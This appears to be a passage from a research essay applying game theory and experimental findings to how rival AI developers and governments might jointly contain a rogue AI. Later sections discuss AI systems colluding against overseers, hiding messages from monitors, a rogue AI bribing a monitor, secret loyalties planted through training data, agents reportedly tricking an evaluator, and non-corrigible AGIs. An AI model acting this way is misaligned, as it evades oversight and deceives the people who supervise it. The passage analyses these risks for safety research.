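A could pay C to do more. Cutting the chance of failure from 20% to 10% takes about 0.7 extra units from each developer. The reduction is worth 2 units to A, so A could cover both its own extra cost and C's and still gain about 0.6. B would gain too. The obstacle is relative gains, since A would be funding a competitor.

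The order in which parties act also matters. Varian shows that when parties choose one after another and can see earlier choices, the weakest-link case reaches its best stable outcome, because an early mover knows that the rest will match its effort up to the level the least worried party wants. In the total-effort case, the same visibility can do harm, because the first mover can visibly do nothing and leave the work to the others. So publishing how well they guard their chips probably helps developers, but announcing in advance how little they will spend on suppression may not.

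Some evidence suggests that existing precautions aren't reaching the weak links. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement by AI safety experts, existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. This is consistent with laggards setting the level of safety, though they may have been badly organised rather than less worried.

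### The largest ally pays most

Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, used similar reasoning to explain why the United States paid so much of NATO's costs. Their example has two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. Each buys defence until another unit would cost more than it is worth to that country alone, and each benefits from what the other buys. Big Atlantis values defence more, so it buys more. Little Atlantis then has more protection than it would have chosen, and buys none. In a more realistic version, Little Atlantis spends some of the money it saves through free protection on defence, but Big Atlantis's share of the costs still exceeds its share of the benefits.

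They tested this on 1964 figures for 14 of NATO's 15 members, leaving out Iceland, which has no armed forces. The United States spent 9.0% of its national product on defence, West Germany 5.5% and Luxembourg 1.7%. Across the 14, the size of a country's economy and the share it spent had a moderate rank correlation of 0.49. Portugal had the second-smallest economy but spent the second-largest share, 7.7%. It was fighting an independence movement in Angola, so much of that spending served Portugal's own aims. According to Kwon's *Retests on the Theory of Collective Action* (1998), the model had lost its predictive power by the 1970s, so it describes a tendency that other incentives can outweigh.

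A leading AI developer resembles Big Atlantis. It has more customers to lose and more valuable models for an intruder to steal, so we should expect it to pay for most of the searching and suppressing. Trailing developers and people who run open-weight copies would pay little. Blomquist and colleagues use the term *privileged group* for parties with enough at stake to provide a public good whatever the others do, and a few leading developers or two great powers might qualify. They would still stop too early, because each counts only its own losses. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review, makes the more general point that companies have too little reason to prevent harms that fall on other people.

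The leader would also find it hard to make the others contribute more. Olson and Zeckhauser point out that a large ally hurts itself most if it carries out a threat to stop contributing, and that the small ally knows this. In the weakest-link tasks, the leader also can't replace a trailing developer's effort with its own, however much it spends.

They also conclude that allies who distrust each other coordinate less well but may keep larger forces, because each also wants forces in case the two fight. The United States and China have cyber units partly because of each other, and both governments will pay for them whether or not a rogue AI ever appears. Rivalry could therefore reduce the shortage of defensive capacity but make it harder to direct that capacity at a shared target.

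### When everyone waits

Varian treats best shot as equivalent to total effort, with the party that has the highest ratio of benefit to cost doing all the work. But in the example with A, B and C, it is also stable for B to do the work. Suppose B has already reduced the chance of failure to 10%. Under the best-shot rule, A can't add to B's effort. It would have to make a complete effort of its own, at a cost of about 3, for an improvement worth 1, so it leaves the job to B. Since either of them could end up doing the work, both may wait, like the two developers described earlier who each hoped that the other would share what it knew.

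The sociologist Andreas Diekmann modelled this kind of waiting in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985). Suppose n companies have each noticed signs of a rogue AI, and one public alarm is enough to protect them all. The alarm is worth b to each company. Each company that raises it bears the full cost c, which is less than b. The companies choose at the same time whether to raise it, without talking to each other.

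A company wants to raise the alarm only if nobody else will. If the companies are identical and have no way of picking one of their number, the only symmetric equilibrium (a stable outcome in which all follow the same rule) has each of them choosing at random. Let q be the probability that a company stays silent. Acting yields b − c for certain. Staying silent yields b unless all n − 1 others are silent too, which is worth b(1 − q^(n−1)) on average. A company is willing to choose at random only if the two are equal:

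b − c = b(1 − q^(n−1)), so q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1))

The probability that all n companies stay silent is q^n, or (c/b)^(n/(n−1)). If raising the alarm costs a fifth of what it is worth to one company, the results are as follows.

| Number of companies | Chance that a given company acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |
| Very many | Close to 0% | Close to 20% |

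The more witnesses there are, the more likely it is that nobody raises the alarm, even though any one of them could protect the whole group by doing so. The companies also gain nothing from this gambling, because each expects b − c on average, the same as if it had simply raised the alarm.

The model probably exaggerates the effect of group size. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) reports that experiments generally confirm that individuals volunteer less in larger groups, but usually don't find that larger groups more often end up with no volunteer. One reason may be that some people like to be the one who helps. In *Let Me, or Let George?* (2017), Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo gave all but one member of a group a $10 bonus and asked for a volunteer to give up some money so that the remaining member would get something too. The share of subjects who volunteered at the first possible moment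 ranged from 15%, when helping cost $4 and donors stayed anonymous, to 36%, when helping cost $1 and the organisers named the donor to the room.

A large crowd will almost certainly contain a few such people, but there are only a handful of leading AI developers. If each of three developers had a 22% chance of being this eager (the figure for cheap, anonymous help), there would be a 47% chance that none of them was. Public credit for whoever raises the alarm might lower that chance, if a company's managers care about credit roughly as much as the subjects did.

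Communication would help more. If the companies agree beforehand which one must raise the alarm, that company has no reason to back out, because it expects the others to stay silent. The choice needn't be fair. The companies could pick the largest one, or rotate the duty every month.

### One unguarded neighbour

Agreeing on one volunteer doesn't work for guarding computing power, because each company has to protect its own. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) begins with airlines. An airline can inspect every bag its own passengers check in and still lose an aircraft to a bomb in a bag transferred from an airline that inspects nothing. AI developers are similarly connected through shared software, suppliers and partners' accounts.

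Suppose there are ten identical developers. An unprotected one has a 20% chance of a direct break-in that does damage worth 100, so protection against direct break-ins is worth 20 if there is no other way in. But each unprotected neighbour also has a 10% chance of passing on an intruder through a trusted connection, which the developer's own protection doesn't stop. If a developer can be ruined only once, its protection is worthless whenever an intruder comes through a neighbour. With k unprotected neighbours, the chance that this doesn't happen is 0.9^k, so protection is worth 20 × 0.9^k.

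Suppose protection costs each of ten parties 10. If the other nine are unprotected, protection is worth only 7.7 to the tenth party, so it won't buy it. If the other nine are protected, it is worth 20, so the tenth party will. Two outcomes are therefore stable, one in which everyone buys protection and one in which nobody does. Kunreuther and Heal found that identical parties face these two outcomes over a wide range of costs and risks. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI agents in finance and also predicts too little investment.

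A few committed developers can move the whole group from no protection to full protection. If three of the ten protect themselves whatever the others do, each of the other seven faces six unprotected neighbours. Protection is then worth 10.6 to each of the seven, and they all buy it. If only two had committed, protection would have been worth 9.6 and nobody would have followed. Heal and Kunreuther (2007), in *Modeling interdependent risks*, show that the smallest group able to tip the rest is also the cheapest. When parties differ, the natural choices for this group are those through which an intruder could reach the most others. For AI, those are probably the large cloud companies, which would make three a plausible size for the group.

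Tipping depends on protection that stops direct attacks but not those that come through neighbours. If a developer's own measures stop both, having well-protected neighbours lowers its risk and gives it less reason to protect itself, just as people have less reason to get vaccinated when those around them already are. But a clever rogue AI turned away by seven companies may concentrate on the remaining three, giving them a stronger reason to protect themselves. I would not count on either effect among thousands of people running open-weight models at home, because a few large companies can't easily watch or persuade them.

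### Three things that a rogue AI changes

These models come from airlines, alliances and public alarms. A rogue AI could differ from all three because the loss might be total and shared by everyone, defenders might have to respond within hours, and they might have to reveal secret capabilities to do so.

Shared defence is mostly easier when everyone stands to lose everything. In the volunteer's dilemma with five companies, if raising the alarm costs 1 and is worth 5 to each company, the chance that nobody raises it is 13%, as shown in the table. If the danger is ruin and the alarm is worth 25 to each, that chance falls below 2%. The burden should also be shared more evenly. Olson and Zeckhauser make an exception for all-out war, when countries want so much defence that they don't cut their own when an ally helps. Britain kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 while American strength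 grew.

But the prospect of a shared catastrophe doesn't by itself make rivals careful. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs, where a catastrophe at any one destroys what all three stand to gain. They still race through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, compared with 69 under a common rule, because each lab counts only its own share of the risk it adds, and speed improves its chance of winning a commercial prize. Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe with racing. Under the common rule, the chance is about 4%. If one lab slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way.

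*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. In its model of two firms, a higher risk of disaster favours slowing down together, and at intermediate risk both racing and joint restraint are stable. The results may differ partly because Gan's labs each choose one level of research for the whole period, while these two firms can change speed at any time in response to what has happened. Fear of a common disaster seems to help most when each rival can see the other's restraint and end its own if the other does.

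The need to respond within hours mostly makes shared defence harder. Companies can't fix a weak link that quickly, so the weakest-link tasks have to be finished before the emergency. They also have no time to agree on a volunteer. In the two-company case, there is a 64% chance that both act at once, which is harmless if they are raising an alarm but could be serious if they are breaking into the same data centre. A deadline stops companies from waiting weeks for someone else to act, but the volunteer's dilemma goes wrong even when each company makes a single, immediate choice.

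A single volunteer may also be unable to stop the rogue AI. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examined three options that the United States could conceivably use alone and at short notice against a rogue AI that had spread worldwide: nuclear explosions in space to damage electronics, a shutdown of the internet, and specialised AI to hunt the rogue. Vermeer found none of them reliable, and concluded that sudden action by one country would be risky and probably insufficient. Other nuclear powers could easily mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear attack. At that stage, the task is no longer a best-shot one, in which one country's effort can be enough for everyone, and each government needs to know beforehand what the others will do.

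Secrecy is almost entirely harmful to shared defence. A spy agency might find a rogue AI because it has already broken into a rival's data centre, and a warning would expose the break-in. The party best placed to detect the threat may therefore have the most to lose by speaking. Blomquist and colleagues note that countries might keep safety tools private to preserve a technological advantage. If secrecy increases a party's loss from raising the alarm from 1 to 2.5, while the alarm's value stays at 5, the chance that all five parties stay silent rises from 13% to 42%. Secrecy also prevents the others from knowing who is best placed to act, so each can assume that a better-informed party is already dealing with the threat. A trusted intermediary could reduce the loss by passing on a warning without its source, although rivals may find an unsourced warning harder to believe.

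With both the higher cost of 2.5 and the higher value of 25, the chance that nobody raises the alarm is about 6%, still lower than the original 13%. This assumes all five parties are sure the danger is real. If each thinks there is only a 10% chance that it is, the expected value of the alarm to each is 2.5, which equals the cost, so nobody has a reason to raise it.

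## Theory of delegated agents: do AI systems inherit their principals' distrust?

In an emergency, rival companies and governments would do much of their detecting, bargaining and acting through AI systems. Those systems have no history of wars or lawsuits with each other, and they could settle details in seconds that would take diplomats weeks. But an intent-aligned system tries to do what its principal wants, and its principal may want the rival to lose, so the owners' distrust may keep their systems from cooperating.

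### Faithful agents and bad outcomes

A *delegation game* is a model in which several principals each act through an agent, and the agents interact. In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) distinguish two ways the principals can lose out. In a control failure, an agent departs from what its principal wants. In a cooperation failure, the agents serve their principals faithfully but work badly together.

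In their example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway, worth 6 to a car, and a beach road, worth 2. If both choose the same road, congestion lowers that value for each car by 3 on the motorway or 2 on the beach road. The motorway is the better choice whether the other car takes the motorway (3 against 2) or the beach road (6 against 0), so both cars take it and get 3 each. If one had taken the beach road, the average would have been 4. So even if each car's payoffs match its passengers' preferences exactly, making alignment perfect, and each car makes its best choice, the passengers are worse off on average than if the cars had taken different roads.

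The loss in this case is small, but Sourbut and colleagues prove that losses can be nearly as large as the game allows, even when the agents are perfectly aligned and perfectly rational. Suppose two developers' agents can earn 100 each by sharing what they know about a rogue AI and 1 each by withholding it. If only one shares, it gets 0 and the other gets 101. Each agent earns 1 more by withholding, whatever the other does, so both withhold and each principal ends up with 1 instead of 100.

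The paper defines four measures, each running from 0 to 1.

| Measure | What it captures | Value when both cars take the motorway |
|---|---|---|
| Individual alignment | How similar an agent's preferences are to its principal's | 1 |
| Individual capability | How close an agent comes to the best result available to it, given what the others do | 1 |
| Collective alignment | How similar the agents' preferences are to each other | Below 1, since each wants the motorway to itself |
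| Collective capability | How much of the gap between the worst stable outcome and the best joint one the agents close | 0 |

These measures can vary independently, so a developer could perfect the first two without improving the others at all. Sourbut and colleagues also derive an upper limit on what the principals lose. If individual alignment and capability are perfect, and each agent's payoffs are on the same scale as its principal's, the limit reduces to:

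loss ≤ (1 − C)(W* − W₀)

Here C is collective capability, W* is the best average payoff the agents could reach together, and W₀ is the average in the worst stable outcome. In the two-developer example, W* is 100 and W₀ is 1, so agents that close 80% of the gap between them leave their principals at most 19.8 short of the best result.

Without the condition about scale, perfect agents guarantee only that no principal could do better unless another did worse. A deal in which one company bears all the losses from a shutdown could meet that standard, so a principal has some reason to keep its agent out of the negotiations.

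In simulations on small random games, the principals' welfare rose with each of the four measures. Alignment mattered more than capability, probably because coordinating is easy when there are only about ten possible outcomes. Capability was also much harder to estimate than alignment from limited observations. Rivals whose systems have never worked together would therefore have little idea how well those systems would work together in a crisis.

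### Why rational parties fail to agree

War destroys things that both sides value, so there is nearly always a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) gave two main reasons why rational leaders fail to find one, private information and the inability to make binding promises. He found a third reason, that some stakes can't be divided, less convincing. Rivals facing a rogue AI may similarly fail to agree on a joint response that would leave them all better off.

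Suppose developers A and B can stop a rogue AI by suspending some of their services, at a total cost of 40. If they don't agree on how to split the cost, B will lose 30. A will lose either 30 or, if its backups are good, 12, and only A knows which. Both would do better in either case if A paid 11 and B paid 29. But A benefits if B believes the figure is 12 even when it is 30, so B can't take A's word for it. B can offer that split, which A will accept in either case, or demand that A pay 29, which A will accept only if it would otherwise lose 30. Demanding 29 is better for B on average if B thinks there is more than about a 5% chance that A would lose 30. If A would lose only 12, it refuses and the rogue AI is not stopped.

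AI agents might reduce this problem. A and B could agree on a program that reads A's internal records and reports only a single number to B, A's likely loss. But the number would be unreliable if A gave the program incomplete or false records, and B, a competitor, would learn from it how vulnerable A is. Both companies would also have to set up the program before the emergency, when opening their systems to a rival looks like a needless risk.

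Better reasoning wouldn't necessarily help rivals' AI systems reach agreement. Torges, in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, argues that even a superintelligent Kennedy and a superintelligent Khrushchev could have failed to settle the Cuban Missile Crisis. Rational parties with private information still need starting beliefs about each other, and no rule of rationality determines which beliefs are right. One AI system might mistake another's serious threat for a bluff. In machine-learning systems, such beliefs could depend on the opponents a system met in training, or even on the random numbers used to start training.

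Fearon's second cause is a *commitment problem*, in which the parties can't agree on a deal because at least one of them would later have a reason to break it. The rising power mentioned earlier can't bind itself to respect others once it is far ahead, so its rival may prefer to fight now. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies this reasoning to rival states and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war, with commitment problems as the more important cause. Joint defence raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale. If B lends A a tool for breaking into data centres on the understanding that A will delete it when the crisis ends, B has to trust A to do so.

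Rivals can trust an obedient AI agent's promises no more than its principal's, because the principal can retrain, replace or overrule the agent at any time. To make the agent's promises binding, the principal would have to give up the power to overrule it, which most current safety work is meant to preserve.

Fearon points out that when a stake can't be divided, states can usually compensate each other, trade one issue against another, take turns or draw lots. Powell (2006) argues that indivisibility is a commitment problem. Suppose only one government can command the joint defence. The two governments could toss a coin, and both might prefer that to no joint defence, but the loser has to accept the result. AI agents could run a lottery that neither side could rig, but they couldn't make the losing government obey it.

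Torges adds a difficulty that remains even if everyone is honest and every promise is binding. A and B may both prefer suspending either company's models to suspending neither, while each prefers to suspend the other's. There are then several acceptable deals and no obvious way to choose between them. An agent that accepted any acceptable deal would be easy to exploit, so its developer may train it to reject offers it considers unfair, and two developers may train their agents to have different ideas of fairness.

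People also differ over what is fair. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Torges cites research in which average offers from Western university students were usually 42–48%, while those across fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25% to 57%. Letting more capable systems choose a fairness rule may not help, because each rule favours somebody and the systems would have to bargain over which one to use.

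Torges thinks today's developers could agree more easily than their future systems, because they don't yet know which rule would favour them. They could train compatible systems, or test their systems against each other before release. That seems more realistic than expecting that two systems will happen to have the same idea of a fair split in an emergency.

### How agents could come to trust each other

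Software can do something that people can't, which is to let another party read exactly how it will decide. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, showed that this is enough to produce cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Take the earlier dilemma, in which A and B get 3 each if both share their information and 2 each if both withhold it, while a lone withholder gets 4 and a lone sharer 1. Each developer now submits a program that makes the choice, and each program can read the other's text before choosing. Both developers submit this one:

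If the other program is identical to this one, share. Otherwise, withhold.

The two texts match, so both programs share, and each developer gets 3. If A submits anything else, B's program withholds, and A gets at most 2. Neither developer can gain by changing its program, so the arrangement is stable even without a court to enforce it or later rounds in which to punish cheating.

Tennenholtz proved a more general result for any number of players. Programs of this type can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could secure if all the others tried to hold its payoff down. These outcomes include the fair deals but also many lopsided ones, so the players still have to choose among them.

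Requiring identical programs makes the arrangement fragile, since one extra comma would end the cooperation. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) replaced the comparison of texts with mathematical proof. A program of the type they describe shares only if it can prove that the other program will share with it. Although each program's choice depends on the other's, a result in mathematical logic implies that two such programs will both find a proof and share, if they can search through long enough proofs. Such a program also can't be exploited, because it never shares without proof.

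Rivals would probably see only part of each other's systems. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) studied a prisoner's dilemma among eight programs and varied how much each program could learn about its opponent. With full transparency, universal defection was still stable, but when they simulated populations in which more successful programs spread, every population ended in full cooperation. With partial transparency, cooperation rose with how much the programs could see. With no transparency, a program can't respond to its opponent, so the game is an ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

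A rough calculation shows how much transparency rivals might need. Suppose that B's agent detects a cheating agent with probability *d* and withholds when it does, and that it never mistakes an honest agent for a cheat. Cheating then earns A 4 if it goes undetected and 2 if it doesn't, so cheating pays only if *d* is below one-half. But if A also cares about getting ahead, with the sensitivity k from Grieco's formula, an undetected cheat is worth 4 + 3k to A. Inspection now deters A only if:

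*d* > (1 + 3k)/(2 + 3k)

The threshold is 80% for k = 1 and about 91% for k = 3. Transparency can therefore substitute for trust, but bitter rivals need more transparency than mild competitors do.

The most direct way to enforce a deal would be for A and B to jointly design an AI system to do it. They could give it access to both companies' records and let it impose a penalty of 2 on either company for withholding information. In the dilemma above, withholding would then earn 2 instead of 4 if the other side shares, and 0 instead of 2 if it doesn't. Sharing earns 3 and 1 respectively, so both would share. The *AI 2027* scenario includes a similar AI that enforces a treaty. A joint system could also replace the two separate agents, which would remove the need for bargaining between them.

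Torges thinks a joint system would be safer than separate but compatible ones, partly because it would be harder to back out of. The parties would still have to agree on how the system weighs their interests, and running a shared institution would be expensive. Torges knows of no case in which rivals merged their projects to solve a coordination problem like this, and expects developers to prefer common standards. Rivals might more readily accept a joint agent with a narrow job, such as matching traces of a rogue AI across several companies' logs and reporting only the matches.

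### What agents inherit

Before any of this could work with frontier models, people would need to predict what a model will do by inspecting it. Tennenholtz's program has two instructions, while a large language model has billions or trillions of numbers that nobody can read in the same way. Even for the eight small programs studied by Duclaux and colleagues, the machine-checked mathematics ran to about 159,000 lines, and two of the match-ups depend on an open question about the length of proofs. Language models can also write such programs, and in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) they produced deceptive strategies as well as cooperative ones.

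Even if a company understood its model well enough to prove that the model would keep a deal, it would still have to show its rival the model, which is probably its most valuable secret. The rival would also need to know that the company was running that same model on its servers, with no hidden instructions and no second model checking its decisions. And an agent could sincerely promise to share everything it finds while its owner secretly removes files before the agent sees them.

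An agent may also have a *secret loyalty*, a hidden disposition to serve someone other than its apparent principal. An engineer, an executive or a foreign agency that tampered with the training data could create one. The model might behave perfectly for years and act on the loyalty only in an emergency, when normal checks are suspended. Each rival would then have to worry about who controls its own agent as well as the other's. Secret loyalties are even more dangerous in a jointly built enforcer, because whoever corrupts it gains influence over every party. Each side could train its own copy by an agreed procedure and compare the results, but both copies would inherit any flaw in the shared data.

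These obstacles are partly technical, and better tools might reduce them. Rivalry is different, because the more faithfully an agent serves a principal that cares about relative gains, the more of the rivalry it brings to the negotiation. The earlier assurance game became a prisoner's dilemma once k was above one-third, so perfectly aligned agents of such principals would both hold back and get 2 each. Slightly unfaithful agents, which ignored the rivalry and considered only their own side's payoff, could both commit and get 4 each. Neither side would be ahead in either case, so even principals with a high k would prefer that both agents commit.

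Agents would also inherit their principals' delays. Two AI systems might draft a joint plan in seconds, but if it involves shutting down a popular product or entering a foreign data centre, an executive or a minister will want to approve it first. If a rogue AI doubled its number of copies every three hours, it would have 16 times as many after a 12-hour wait for approval.

Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, lists people's lack of trust in good AGIs among the reasons those AGIs might fail to stop bad ones. An obedient system may correctly conclude that only a drastic step will work, but it won't take that step if its principal forbids it. The principal may have good reasons to forbid it, because a loyal AI that asks for permission to disable a rival's data centre looks very much like a rogue AI with a clever excuse. If the principal agrees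 but the rival doesn't, the rival sees an AI attack on its property and can't check the explanation for it.

Principals could authorise some actions in advance, such as sharing a list of hostile network addresses or suspending a company's own suspect accounts, because these do limited damage if the agent is wrong. Disabling someone else's computers can do much more damage, and few principals would let an AI decide to do that on its own. Speed therefore helps most with the simpler parts of joint defence, such as detection and warning. Humans would still decide on the most aggressive measures, with much the same distrust as before.

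### Wider loyalties

If agents inherit distrust because they are loyal to one principal, developers could give them wider loyalties. Torges notes that alignment with a system's own developer prevents conflict only if the systems' goals are identical and both systems know it, and that alignment with society as a whole might bring systems closer to meeting those conditions. An agent that cared about everyone a rogue AI could hurt would consider the rival's losses as well as its own principal's.

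In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose A's agent values each unit B gains as much as *a* units gained by A. If B shares, A's agent gets 3 + 3*a* by sharing and 4 + *a* by withholding. If B withholds, A's agent gets 1 + 4*a* by sharing and 2 + 2*a* by withholding. Sharing is better in both cases when *a* is above one-half. So an agent doesn't have to be perfectly impartial to share, but it does have to care about a competitor more than most companies would want.

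A principal whose agent has wider loyalties loses some control over it. If only A's agent has wider loyalties, it shares, B's agent withholds, and A's principal gets 1 while B's gets 4. If each company must choose between a loyal agent and a widely ethical one, the payoffs are the same as in the original dilemma, except that the companies now choose during training. Each company does better with a loyal agent, whatever the other picks. A law requiring the same commitments from every developer could change that, as could inspections good enough to show which kind of agent a rival has.

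An agent with wider loyalties might also mistake an ordinary malfunction for a global emergency and hand its principal's secrets to a foreign government. A rogue AI could try to cause this mistake, for example by sending the agent forged evidence that its principal is hiding a disaster. Byrnes considers, among other extreme measures, using friendly AGIs that are *non-corrigible*, meaning that people can't correct them or shut them down. Such systems could act against a rogue AI without waiting for anyone, but nobody could stop them if their judgement or values turned out to be bad.

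A narrower commitment would require the principal to give up less control. A developer could train its systems never to help hide a loss of control, and to report certain kinds of evidence to a body the rivals have agreed on, while leaving them loyal to their principal in everything else. The principal could no longer conceal its own escaped model, but it could more easily believe its rivals' promise not to conceal theirs.

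### AI systems that side with each other

The opposite worry is that rivals' AI systems might trust each other too much. People usually raise it in response to a proposal for controlling AI systems whose goals don't match ours. The proposal is to have one company's system watch another's and to reward the watcher for reporting misconduct. Because the two systems have different goals, neither seems to have a reason to protect the other.

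Sceptics reply that the systems could both gain by deceiving their human overseers and dividing the proceeds. If they reason alike, each can predict what the other will do without communicating. If they can inspect each other's code, they can use the conditional commitments described above. They might also hide messages in ordinary text, or agree to build a successor that pursues a mixture of their goals. A less exotic argument is that frequent contact makes collusion easier. Rival colonial powers hated each other but still made deals at the expense of the people they ruled, partly because they negotiated with each other far more often than with those people. AI systems might similarly exchange thousands of messages for each one that a person reads.

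Duclaux and colleagues are mainly concerned with this danger. In their experiments, cooperation between programs represents collusion against an overseer. They also cite reports of incidents in 2026 involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which agents worked together to trick an evaluator. Some agents ended their own runs to get information for the others. But those agents shared a goal, and the systems of two competitors would first have to acquire one.

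Aligned incumbent systems don't want to plot against their principals, because each wants what its principal wants. The danger comes from systems that only appear aligned, and some of the obstacles to cooperation between principals would hinder those systems too. They would have private information and conflicting ideas about how to divide the gains, and each would have to trust the others to keep the bargain after people had lost control. A plot among several systems can also fail if a single one reports it. If each of five systems had a 30% chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance that none would is about 17%. But systems with similar training may well make the same choice, and then the chance that none reports it could be as high as 70%.

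Many of the tools that AI systems could use to trust each other would also help people supervise them. If one system can verify another's intentions by inspecting its code, developers could run the same check. If systems identify themselves to each other by exchanging messages, an overseer can pose as an AI and ask what they are planning. This argument is weaker for very capable systems, which might understand each other in ways that people can't follow, and it doesn't apply to plots that need no communication.

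A rogue AI could exploit any sympathy between AI systems. It could ask a company's AI monitor to overlook its traces, and offer something in return, without any person seeing the request. Developers could make this harder by limiting what their systems can see of outside systems and by recording every exchange between them. But Duclaux and colleagues' results suggest that rival defenders' agents also cooperate less when they can see less of each other. A company that blocks all private contact with outside AI systems would protect its monitor from bribery but also cut it off from a rival's monitor that had found the same intruder.

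## Experiments with people and with AI agents

Game theory gives definite answers when everyone knows the payoffs and acts on them, but neither people nor AI systems reliably do. Experiments can show how they behave in practice. For decades, economists and psychologists have run experiments in which volunteers face a shared danger, usually with a few euros or dollars at stake. More recently, researchers have begun giving AI agents similar problems.

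### Paying to avoid a shared loss

The biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues published the best-known experiment of this kind in 2008. They put students in groups of six and gave each €40. In each of ten rounds, a student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a climate fund, and the group had to collect €120 by the end. If it did, the students kept whatever they hadn't paid in. If it fell short, they risked losing everything they had left. The risk was 90% for ten groups, 50% for another ten and 10% for the last ten, and the students knew their group's risk from the start.

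| Risk of loss if the group fails | Average kept if everyone pays €20 | Average kept if nobody pays | Groups that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

At a 10% risk, refusing to pay was sensible. At 50%, paying and not paying were worth the same on average, and nine out of ten groups failed. The results at 90% are more worrying, because half the groups failed even though all six members knew the target and the risk, and stood to keep five times as much on average by succeeding as by paying nothing. So governments that fully believed in the danger from a rogue AI might still not contribute enough to stop it.

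Talking seems to help. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* describes a similar game in which groups did better when players could tell each other how they felt and how they expected things to go, even if the members came from different cultures. Free-riders ignored the messages, but players who were already willing to contribute became more likely to keep contributing after their group had fallen behind.

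Milinski's students knew that €120 would be enough, but nobody will know in advance how much effort it takes to contain a rogue AI. Barrett and Dannenberg's *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* followed up their 2012 experiment, in which groups had to contribute enough to avoid a climate catastrophe. Players who knew where the danger began could coordinate to avoid it, even when they were unsure how much damage the catastrophe would do. When they were unsure where the danger began, cooperation collapsed.

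An invented example shows why. Ten developers can each put up to 20 units of effort into containing a rogue AI. A developer loses 1 for each unit it contributes, and every developer loses 30 if containment fails. If everyone knows that 150 units are needed, the developers are in an assurance game. When nine of them contribute 15 units each, the tenth will too, because it would rather lose 15 than 30. Now suppose the developers know only that the requirement is between 100 and 200 units, with all values equally likely. One more unit then lowers the chance of failure by at most one percentage point, which is worth 0.3 to the developer who loses 1 by contributing it. Nobody contributes, although each unit beyond the first 100 would be worth 3 to the ten developers together.

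If the range of possible requirements is *w* units wide, a unit within it is worth 30/*w* to the developer who contributes it, so the developer can gain by contributing only when *w* is below 30. Narrowing the range from 100 units to 40 would achieve nothing, but narrowing it to 20 would make full cooperation stable again. Barrett and Dannenberg's theory predicts such a dividing line, and in their laboratory experiments behaviour was highly sensitive to the amount of uncertainty near that line.

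Early estimates of what it would take to contain a rogue AI could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, which is far beyond the level of uncertainty at which cooperation breaks down. Even if rivals pooled their evidence, they might still disagree too much for the pooling to help. However, *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that players cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face none.

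### Enemies in common

The danger in the climate games has no aims of its own, but a rogue AI would be an opponent, and people have long believed that a shared opponent brings rivals together. *Common‐Enemy Effects* (De Jaegher, 2021) defines a common-enemy effect as any increase in cooperation that comes from facing a common enemy, whether that enemy is a person, a group or nature. A strategic explanation is that each party's effort matters more to the outcome under threat. A psychological explanation is that people come to see the others as part of their own group.

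The most famous experiments on whether a common enemy unites rivals took place at American summer camps. Sherif's *Superordinate Goals in the Reduction of Intergroup Conflict* describes how his team divided boys of about 11 and 12 into two groups and set them against each other in tournaments, until they were raiding each other's cabins. In 1949, the team reunited the groups by giving them a common enemy. Sherif did not use this method again in 1954, because he thought that uniting some groups against others leads to larger conflicts in the long run.

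Instead, the 1954 boys faced problems that neither group could solve alone, such as a water shortage and a broken-down vehicle needed to fetch food. Eating and watching films together had only given them more chances to insult each other, but a series of shared tasks changed their attitudes. In one group, the share of friends the boys chose from the other group rose from almost none to 23%. In the other, it reached 36%. The harshest judgements (for example, that everyone in the other group was a "stinker") fell from 21% of ratings to 1.5% in one group.

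Sherif reported no later check on whether the friendliness lasted. He also stressed that the improvement was cumulative, so rivals who had never worked together before a rogue AI appeared shouldn't expect a single emergency to have the same effect. The boys cooperated on tasks that required both groups, whereas a company might think it can find the rogue AI by itself.

Adults respond to common enemies too. A researcher's account published by SPSP, a society of social psychologists, describes experiments in which a shared enemy changed how people, including Jewish and Arab participants in Israel, sorted others into "us" and "them". *The Enemy of My Enemy*, by Stringhi, Gil-Gallen and Albertazzi, reports an experiment in which pairs of people played a prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, without knowing when it would end. When two pairs also competed against each other, cooperation within pairs rose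 by 16 percentage points, although winning brought no money. *Unity through rivalry* (2026), a later version of the same study, adds that the effect grew as players gained experience.

Many of those players switched from never cooperating to grim trigger, a strategy of cooperating until the other player defects and then never cooperating again. This works well when each player can see exactly what the other did. Rivals hunting a rogue AI often couldn't see that, and under grim trigger a single misread log, or a single attack forged to look like the other rival's, would permanently end their cooperation.

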